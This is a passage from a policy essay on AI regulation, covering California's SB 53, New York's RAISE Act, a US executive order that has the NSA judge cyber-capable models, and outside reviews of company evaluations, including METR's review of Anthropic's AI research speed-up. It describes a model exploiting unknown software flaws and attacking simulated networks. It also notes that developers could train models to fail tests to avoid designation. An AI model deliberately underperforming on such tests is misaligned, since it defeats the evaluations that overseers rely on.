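| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
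| SB 53 as enacted | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

OpenAI's figures are at least 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times for damage, taking "thousands" as 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion. Anthropic gives no figures. In the RSP it uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and it notes in a footnote that this isn't the definition in SB 53. Legislators evidently didn't copy their figures from either company.

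California and New York may have copied their harm thresholds from each other. By June 2025, New York's bill had thresholds of 100 casualties and $1 billion in damage. The Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis of California's SB 53 gives nearly the same thresholds, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By September, California had halved the casualty figure, and New York adopted the lower number the following year. The committee's September analysis lists many amendments that narrowed SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, but it gives no reason for the lower casualty figure, which widened the bill.

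A cyberattack that caused $3 billion of damage would count as a catastrophe under California law but would be far too small to count as severe harm in OpenAI's framework, so a developer's legally required framework has to cover smaller disasters than its voluntary one. However, the developer still chooses its own capability threshold and could set it high.

Legislators also settled part of the argument over baselines. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exclude risks from information that the public can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion by showing that last year's model gives the same answers. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. For its novel weapons tier, Anthropic uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the two companies could reach different conclusions about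 the same model.

### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53. The maximum penalty for each violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and would have required independent audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. Legislators dropped the audits and cut the penalty to address opponents' concerns. The state's first annual summary of safety incidents isn't due until January 2027, so there is little official evidence yet of how the law works.

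The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its maximum penalties are a tenth of those in the original act, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. In other respects it is stricter than SB 53. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and New York's Department of Financial Services can make regulations to implement the act. DWT points out that no Californian agency has such broad power. The department might use this power to require more specific frameworks. But the act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so a company would probably contest any attempt to impose a threshold.

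Federal action could displace both laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned the following month that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act. In April DWT wrote that both laws "could be prime targets". By then Trump had published a policy framework that called for pre-empting state laws that regulate "AI development".

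An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. SB 53 expressly doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, and both states can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. In a proposal for federal law, Anthropic argued that Congress shouldn't pre-empt the states unless it enacts a regime at least as strong as the proposal's strictest measures.

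### Tested practice or ratified choices

Supporters of these laws see them as building on what companies have already tried. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. It later argued that the law would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as models improved or competition intensified. The law also requires companies that had done less to publish frameworks. California's legislature found that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public.

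Within two months of SB 53 taking effect, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and withdrew a central commitment, partly because of competition. It did so openly and gave its reasons. SB 53 can force a company to be open about such a change to the framework the law requires, but not to keep the commitment.

The frameworks have also been tested only in a limited sense. Companies have tried writing and following them, and have learned which parts were impractical. This experience doesn't show that a framework prevents disasters, and it has led both Anthropic and OpenAI to make theirs less specific.

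Critics think the laws largely ratify what the companies had already chosen to do. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), preferred the original RAISE Act because it offered "recourse against companies that fail to protect the public". The group also wanted federal agencies to set and enforce formal standards, though it suggested that these could draw on best practices from the companies' own commitments. The two sides therefore agree that industry practice is a reasonable starting point but disagree about whether someone outside the company should decide which practices are good enough.

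The critics have the better case on that question, and they have some support from Anthropic. Its July 2026 RSP concludes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and "which such arguments are adequate". Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act expressly assigns those decisions to anyone.

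## Cyber capability and the "covered frontier model"

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, determines which AI models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced a model that it wouldn't release generally, largely because of the model's hacking skills. The announcement probably helped prompt the order, but the government is supposed to measure models' hacking skills itself, in secret.

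### What Anthropic reported in April

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its first for a model it wasn't making generally available. In the company's tests, the model found flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their developers didn't know about, and it often turned these flaws into working attacks with little human help. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work under its Project Glasswing programme.

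Mythos solved all 35 public hacking exercises that Anthropic ran, on every attempt, and Anthropic concluded that the exercises no longer revealed much about leading models. On 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in real software, Mythos scored 83%, compared with 67% for its predecessor. It also far outperformed earlier models at exploiting known bugs in the Firefox browser. A referee might have queried the Firefox result, because Anthropic had left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage from an attack, and almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs.

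Anthropic's own safety framework didn't require it to hold Mythos back, according to a footnote in the card. The card assesses chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research under that framework, and covers cyberattacks in a separate chapter. Officials who wanted to adopt the standard Anthropic used for Mythos would have found no published threshold to copy.

### What outsiders tested before the order

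The most informative outside check came from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag", and larger simulations in which it must attack a whole network. Mythos succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

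The institute tested a newer version in May, and Shah (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

| Simulation | April version | May version |
|---|---|---|
| Company network | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Industrial control system | Never finished | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |

Even a 30% success rate is worrying if an attacker can keep trying. Five independent attempts would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert defenders. The simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

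These results support Anthropic's general claim of a large advance, but they don't test its most alarming claim, about unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, because the institute reported only on exercises and simulated networks. Software makers could in principle check that claim by confirming reported flaws before fixing them, but the card's cyber chapter gives no count of confirmed flaws.

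The institute's tests may also overlap with evidence already in the card. Anthropic reported that unnamed outside testers had seen Mythos finish a company-network simulation and fail at an industrial one. Those testers may well have been the institute, although the card and the institute give different estimates of how long the company-network simulation would take a person.

No American results have been published to compare with the British ones. Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit within NIST, was examining Mythos's hacking ability. Reuters couldn't confirm the report, and NIST lists no CAISI evaluation of the model.

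### From the draft to the signed order

Officials had sources of information besides the system card. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that Anthropic had briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on Mythos, and that the NSA was already using the model. These private briefings and first-hand experience may have alarmed the government more than anything Anthropic published.

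In May, Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) connected the planned order to the administration's concern about "advanced cyber-focused AI models like Anthropic's Mythos". The signed text names neither the company nor the model, so this link rests on news reports and timing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also a cause for concern. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the British institute had estimated in February that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both models then substantially exceeded that trend.

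The White House reportedly showed companies a draft of the order on 19 May. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which developers would submit certain models for review at least 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with AI executives present, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to The Washington Times (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceX and the investor David Sacks reportedly spoke to him before the postponement. OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

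The version Trump signed 12 days later reduced the 90 days to "up to 30". It also changed the starting point, which could offset the reduction. The draft counted back from a model's release, while the order counts back from its release to "other trusted partners". If those partners had a model for 60 days before the public did, the government could still see it 90 days before the public. But the draft's 90 days were a minimum, and the order's 30 are a maximum. No public account shows who asked for the change. If the objectors did, they changed the order's most prominent number by lobbying, without a technical report.

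### How section 3 works

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a procedure for identifying covered frontier models but does not define them. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the threshold. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

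The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework. It lets a developer ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose which trusted partners get the model next. Section 3 doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

Anthropic had also given a powerful model to selected defenders first, through Project Glasswing. The drafters may not have taken the idea from Anthropic, since companies had restricted early access to risky models before. Still, if they took anything specific from the Mythos episode, it was more likely this way of releasing a model than a measure of capability.

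Critics have questioned how voluntary the arrangement is. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, warned that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right about models already on sale, which the agency can test without the developer's help. To test an unreleased model, it needs access from the developer, who can refuse. In September, Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

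Companies may find it harder to refuse the American government. Semafor reported in June that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The order gives the government no power to license models, but a company negotiating with the White House over other matters may not feel free to say no.

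### After the August deadline

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". The official didn't say the benchmark was complete, and the order treats it as a separate task. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, described many conversations with AI companies, but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that his remarks didn't establish that the early-access programme was fully operational. No official is known to have publicly confirmed that the benchmark was ready on time, or that the NSA has used it to designate a model.

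Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Unnamed people familiar with meetings at the White House told Axios that, under the framework, a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that the last two conditions have no clear definition. The UK's summit definition relied on a model's rank and the 2023 white paper's on its danger, while this one apparently requires both.

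The exclusion of open models, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to justify on grounds of danger. In July CAISI (2026) and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were due for release that month. It finished the simulated company network in 1 of 10 attempts, which no model before Mythos had done. It was well behind the leading American models, and an American voluntary scheme couldn't have bound its developer. But the reported exclusion also covers American open models. A review before release would be most useful for open models, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

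### Whether public American evaluations stopped

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. According to Gizmodo's summary, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded to the report by writing to Cairncross on 26 June. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI's results "are no longer being published".

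That was too sweeping. Khanna's own letter cites the joint report on Kimi K3, and in July CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. NIST's list now includes an item on its successor, GLM-5.3, but no evaluation of a named American model since the order. The Kimi report compares Kimi K3 with American models but doesn't name them. The most capable ones completed 28.5 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 17 for Kimi K3.

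So public testing of Chinese models continued, while the public still learns little from the government about American ones. The reported instruction may have changed less than the headlines implied, because the evaluations NIST lists from CAISI's first year, before the order, were of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. The government did publish tests of American models in 2024, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute.

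### Secrecy and accountability

Government testing removes an obvious weakness of company reports. Anthropic chose most of the tests for Mythos and had a commercial interest in how people read the results, whereas the NSA doesn't sell AI models. But the NSA could gain from a low threshold, because covered status makes a model eligible for early government access. "We want access to all the models," Kosiba said. The agency has been using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. That work gives it a reason to want access, but also makes it well qualified to judge hacking ability.

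Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. A realistic test might include unpatched software flaws or techniques the NSA itself uses, and publishing those would help attackers. Developers could also train a model on published questions to raise its score, or train it to fail them to avoid designation. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the secrecy may be partly unavoidable.

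These arguments are much stronger for hiding the test questions than for hiding everything else. An exam board keeps its questions secret but publishes the syllabus and the pass mark. Similarly, Tech Policy Press suggests pairing classified tests with a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review. The case for withholding the framework is weaker still. The order doesn't classify it, and the White House official who defended keeping it private didn't claim it was classified.

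As with uplift studies, small design choices can decide the result of a hacking test, so outsiders need to know how it works. Suppose the NSA covered any model that finished a simulated network in at least half of its attempts. By the British results, the April version of Mythos would fall below the threshold and the May version above it. But with only ten attempts each, the 95% confidence intervals for their true success rates run from about 11% to 60% and from about 31% to 83%, so luck could account for the difference. The computing budget could also affect the score. The British institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, a point at which Mythos still did better with a larger budget, and a lower limit could have produced a lower score. Outsiders can take the number of attempts and the token limit into account because the institute published both.

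The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The agencies involved may also lack the staff and equipment for the job. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to federal agencies have undermined trust in the government's ability to oversee AI. CISA, which must help build the benchmark, reportedly had no access to Mythos in April. The White House Accord of September provides for outside auditors, but only for the companies.

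Secrecy also makes it impossible to trace the threshold to its source. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, but nobody has disclosed what they asked for or whether companies also advised on the benchmark. Readers could compare the text of Executive Order 14110 with a white paper and find the same odd phrase in both, but the public has no way to check whether the NSA took its threshold from a company's safety framework.

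## Which checks on the evidence were missing

Nobody outside the government can find out whether the NSA's classified hacking benchmark is a good test. Anyone can read a system card, but the company that wrote it also chose the tests. Peer review alone wouldn't fix either problem, because evidence can fail several different checks before regulators use it in a rule.

### Six checks

Suppose a company reports that 30% of novices completed a dangerous laboratory task with its model's help, compared with 15% without it, and a legislature wants to base a rule on that doubling.

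Refereeing is the outside review a journal arranges before publication. A referee might object that the company recruited too few novices. Independence depends on whether the people who ran or judged the study gain from a particular answer. A consultant who hopes the company will hire her again isn't fully independent, however honest she is. Disclosure means publishing enough about the methods and data for an outsider to follow every step, including the tests that went badly. Replication means that someone else repeats the study and gets about the same result. Validity depends on how well the test matches the risk. Success at a safe laboratory exercise may not predict success at making a weapon. As a last check, the people who write the rule should make it reflect the study's uncertainty. If the error range ran from no effect to a fourfold increase, for example, they could make the threshold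 provisional.

Evidence can pass one of these checks and fail another. Two people with the same records will count nearly the same number of training operations, so compute figures replicate well, but they measure danger poorly. A company can publish all its data and still have an interest in the result. An outside evaluator can reach its own conclusions but have to withhold most of its evidence.

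### The cases compared

| Check | Capability list in section 3(k) | 10^26 FLOP | OpenAI's uplift study and NIST's draft | Company frameworks in state law | Cyber threshold under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refereeing | No: it appeared in a white paper | No: it appeared in the same paper's appendix | No: OpenAI published the study itself | No: companies publish frameworks as policy | No: Anthropic's card had no referees, and the NSA's benchmark is secret |
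| Independence | Partly: company staff and outsiders wrote it together | Partly: the same mixed group wrote it | Partly: a consultancy set and graded the tasks, but OpenAI ran the study | No: each company sets and applies its own thresholds | Partly: the NSA doesn't sell models, but it wants access to them |
| Disclosure | Yes: the argument and its sources are public | No: the paper gives no reason for this figure over 10^25 | Mostly: OpenAI published the design, scores and statistical corrections | Partly: the policies are public, but much of the evidence behind decisions isn't | No: the benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished |
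| Replication | Not applicable: the list is a judgement | Partly: outsiders can redo the cost estimate, but not the choice of figure | Partly: later trials used other tasks and models | No: outsiders lack the internal data | Partly: British officials tested Mythos, but can't repeat the NSA's tests |
| Validity | Weak: one key example involved a type of model that the definition excludes | Weak: compute tracks capability, but no data tied it to danger | Partly: written answers stood in for laboratory work | Unknown: nobody has shown that frameworks prevent disasters | Unknown: outsiders don't know what the benchmark measures |
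| Uncertainty carried into the rule | No: the authors thought the definition too imprecise for regulation | Barely: the order called the figure interim, then SB 53 made it permanent | Mostly: NIST asked for adequate samples and cited a critic | No: legislators wrote of "best practice" although Anthropic had admitted flaws in its tests | Unknown: the NSA hasn't said how it allows for chance |

Peer review would have made the clearest difference to the uplift study. A good referee would have asked OpenAI which outcome it had chosen in advance and whether 25 people per group were enough to detect an effect of realistic size. But a referee who sees a study only after the data are collected can correct the conclusions but not the sample. NIST's drafters dealt with the sample size themselves, which suggests that careful officials can do some of a referee's work.

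A referee would probably also have objected to the white paper's drug-discovery example. Objecting that the list of capabilities was vague would have achieved less, because the authors had already acknowledged this.

A referee would have wanted a reason for the exact figure of 10^26. The authors might then have removed it, or they might equally have added another caveat to a paper that already had plenty. They had offered the number as an example, declined to recommend it and suggested a formula for lowering it. If the White House drafters took the figure from the paper, they left out most of the caveats that came with it. If they got it elsewhere, refereeing the paper would have changed nothing. Either way, the failure was in how the figure was adopted, which journals don't control.

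The main complaint against company frameworks is that companies set their own thresholds and can change them, which is a problem of authority more than of evidence. A referee might have noticed that Anthropic had no reliable way to measure its sixfold safety margin. But a referee can't tell from reading a document whether the company does what it promises.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lapse of this kind. Anthropic began using filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging, so nobody could find the affected traffic later without going back to the raw transcripts.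 When Anthropic had one of its models search them, it flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Anthropic disclosed all this itself, and the damage may have been small. Still, an auditor with access to the servers might have found the gap, which no referee could have done by reading the company's announcement of its safeguards.

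For the cyber threshold, a referee could have asked why Anthropic's Firefox test left out the browser's main protection. Only someone with a security clearance could review the NSA's benchmark.

### How much companies disclose

Regulators can't observe a model's capabilities directly. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that regulators act on public signals such as leaderboards, technical reports and news of incidents. Regulators of clinical trials and aviation rely on similar signals, but mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting make those signals more dependable. AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much of their testing to describe.

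Assessments of what companies publish have found large gaps. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 list of uplift trials was blank for most companies. But the list left out OpenAI's study, so a blank could mean that a company had run no trial or that it had reported one elsewhere.

The evaluator METR looked more closely at one document, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic publishes these reports periodically to cover its models together, in addition to a system card for each model. In this one, it concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate to establish it. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also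 found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which in a survey of 20 people moves the result by five percentage points.

METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of faster research. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

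This exchange came close to peer review. METR raised objections, Anthropic planned changes, and METR wrote a second review of the revised version it expected. But the report and the model were already public, and the review should have come first.

A longer report doesn't make up for a lack of independent review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 60 pages on misaligned models alone, and one section contains "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A language model may well catch errors that tired colleagues miss, but a review by the company's own product doesn't make the assessment more independent.

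### Whether the tests measure the danger

Full disclosure wouldn't help much if the tests measured the wrong thing. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI regulation relies on a science of testing that doesn't exist. Biden's executive order, for instance, called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" without specifying how to carry them out.

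AI has been compared with cars. American regulators crash-test cars mainly at 35 miles per hour and don't need to repeat the test at every lower speed. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a slower crash, with less deceleration, puts less force on the car. This theory lets one test stand in for thousands of crashes that nobody has staged. In drug trials, researchers similarly use biology to judge which differences between patients, such as body weight, are likely to matter, and therefore whom to recruit.

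Nobody has a comparable theory for language models. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests from children. A regulator tries six requests, and the toy refuses the three dangerous ones and answers the rest. But all the dangerous requests contain the word "help", and none of the safe ones do. The toy may have learned only to refuse requests containing that word, in which case it will answer "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that no benchmark of any size can show how a model will behave in future, because nobody knows which features of a request it responds to.

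That objection is serious for any test meant to certify a model as safe, but much weaker for a test of a dangerous capability. If a model breaks into a simulated company network, evaluators don't need a theory of its inner workings to know that it can. A randomised uplift trial can likewise estimate how much a model helped the participants without explaining why. Stanovsky and colleagues themselves accept that regulated drugs sometimes have side effects that nobody can explain.

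A test that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the testers may have prompted the model badly or real attackers may be more patient than volunteers. A rule that adds safeguards after a positive result therefore needs less scientific support than one that waives them after a negative result.

Tests also stop measuring improvement once a model solves every task, as Mythos did with the public hacking exercises. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure".

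Keeping the questions secret, as the NSA does, stops developers from training a model on the answers, but it doesn't make the questions relevant. Dave and colleagues explored this in a simulation of companies, customers, funders and a regulator. When the simulated evaluator switched from public to private benchmarks, the gap between scores and users' satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but grew on a few. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it is weak evidence about real markets, and customer satisfaction is very different from hacking. But in both cases, a test can be hard to cheat on and still measure the wrong thing.

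### METR's review of Anthropic's research speed-up

The fullest outside review so far concerned a threshold that no law has yet copied, the one in Anthropic's safety framework for AI that accelerates AI research. If models help to build their successors, abilities could grow faster than people can notice and fix problems. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the framework's July 2026 version. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automation rather than more computing power or other inputs.

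In the public version of its August risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

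In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By Brinsa's account, METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public version omitted Anthropic's own doubt about whether the threshold had been crossed. Unlike the caveats on the 10^26 figure, which officials dropped when they wrote a rule, these were removed inside the company before any official could read them.

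The difference between the two versions is the firmest finding from this episode, because establishing it only required comparing the texts. No outsider could have compared them without access to the private version.

METR published the review on 5 November with a broader study, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa notes that they didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

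Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Within hours, AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", leaving out both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

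The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's threshold of two falls inside both ranges, so the index can't show whether the company had crossed it. Access to unreleased models did make the estimate more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the released models could attribute the whole change to a single jump with Mythos. Including the unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

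METR's baseline is also different: it uses the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025, while Anthropic uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. This is a concern because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose, for illustration, that the index rose by 10 points a year during METR's baseline period and by 19 points a year afterwards. The speed-up would be 1.9 by METR's baseline. If the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much was 12 points a year, it would be only 1.6 by Anthropic's definition.

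The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the original pace. Whether that meets a threshold of two depends on how strictly one reads "plausibly attributable". Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

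In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher average estimate, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra's reasoning shows that it needn't contradict a doubling of the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If each contributes one unit a year, doubling the total from two to four with the same growth in computing power requires three units from algorithms. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and the computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling the output takes 3², or nine times, as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. This calculation depends on simple assumptions and shows only that the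 staff's estimate is possible.

Readers can't judge the rest of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that publishing this material could help other developers accelerate. That is a serious reason when acceleration is the danger in question, though the secrecy also protects Anthropic from competitors. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

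The public therefore has to trust METR, so its independence matters. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Dave and colleagues warn about evaluators who take money from the companies they assess, but dependence on access can create a similar pressure.

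Anthropic also controlled the scope. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, so METR reached no conclusion on that. The terms were still better than for an earlier review of another part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. In November METR had far more access but could publish less of what it saw.

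Five days after METR's report appeared, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) quotes the announcement in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic cited "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

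An earlier version of the prospectus had already said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, so there is little reason to credit METR with the change. METR also did not confirm the determination. Anthropic based it partly on a forecast, and the material it had redacted included its own forecasts. METR published no forecasts for future models, so outsiders have little to check Anthropic's expectation against until those models exist.

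## Whether rules should wait for reviewed evidence

Since outsiders can check so little of what AI companies report, it may seem safer to make no rules until someone has checked more. The argument for waiting has four steps:

1. AI companies supply much of the evidence that regulators use.
2. That evidence leans towards the companies' interests.
3. Rules built on it inherit the lean.
4. Regulators should therefore wait for evidence that independent experts have reviewed.

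Governor Newsom came close to saying that rules should wait for reviewed evidence when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, writing that regulation must be "based on empirical evidence and science". A few months later, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they know how much risk AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Neither was worried about company evidence in particular. The argument for waiting is odd because it uses a complaint that the industry's critics often make, that its safety reports are unreviewed, to support a delay that its investors would like.

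### What companies send to regulators

The first step is close to a charge of information capture, which means gaining influence over a regulator by controlling the information it uses to make decisions. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described one form of it, in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage in rulemaking through the volume of technical material they submit.

American agencies generally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before finishing it, so the comments are a natural place to look for the evidence agencies receive. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the comments on 40 federal dockets about AI, each a proposed rule or a request for information that led to some government response. They dropped very short comments and near-identical ones from campaigns, which left 2,664.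 They then used language models to extract the citations and classified each cited source by type.

| Commenters | Citations in a comment of equal length (business = 1) | Own research, as a share of research cited | Preprints, as a share of own research cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 15.6% | 64.1% |
| Trade groups and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.6% | 28.6% |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 15.6% | 18.5% |
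| Civil society | 2.32 | 13.7% | 48.6% |
| Universities | 2.40 | 40.3% | 38.5% |

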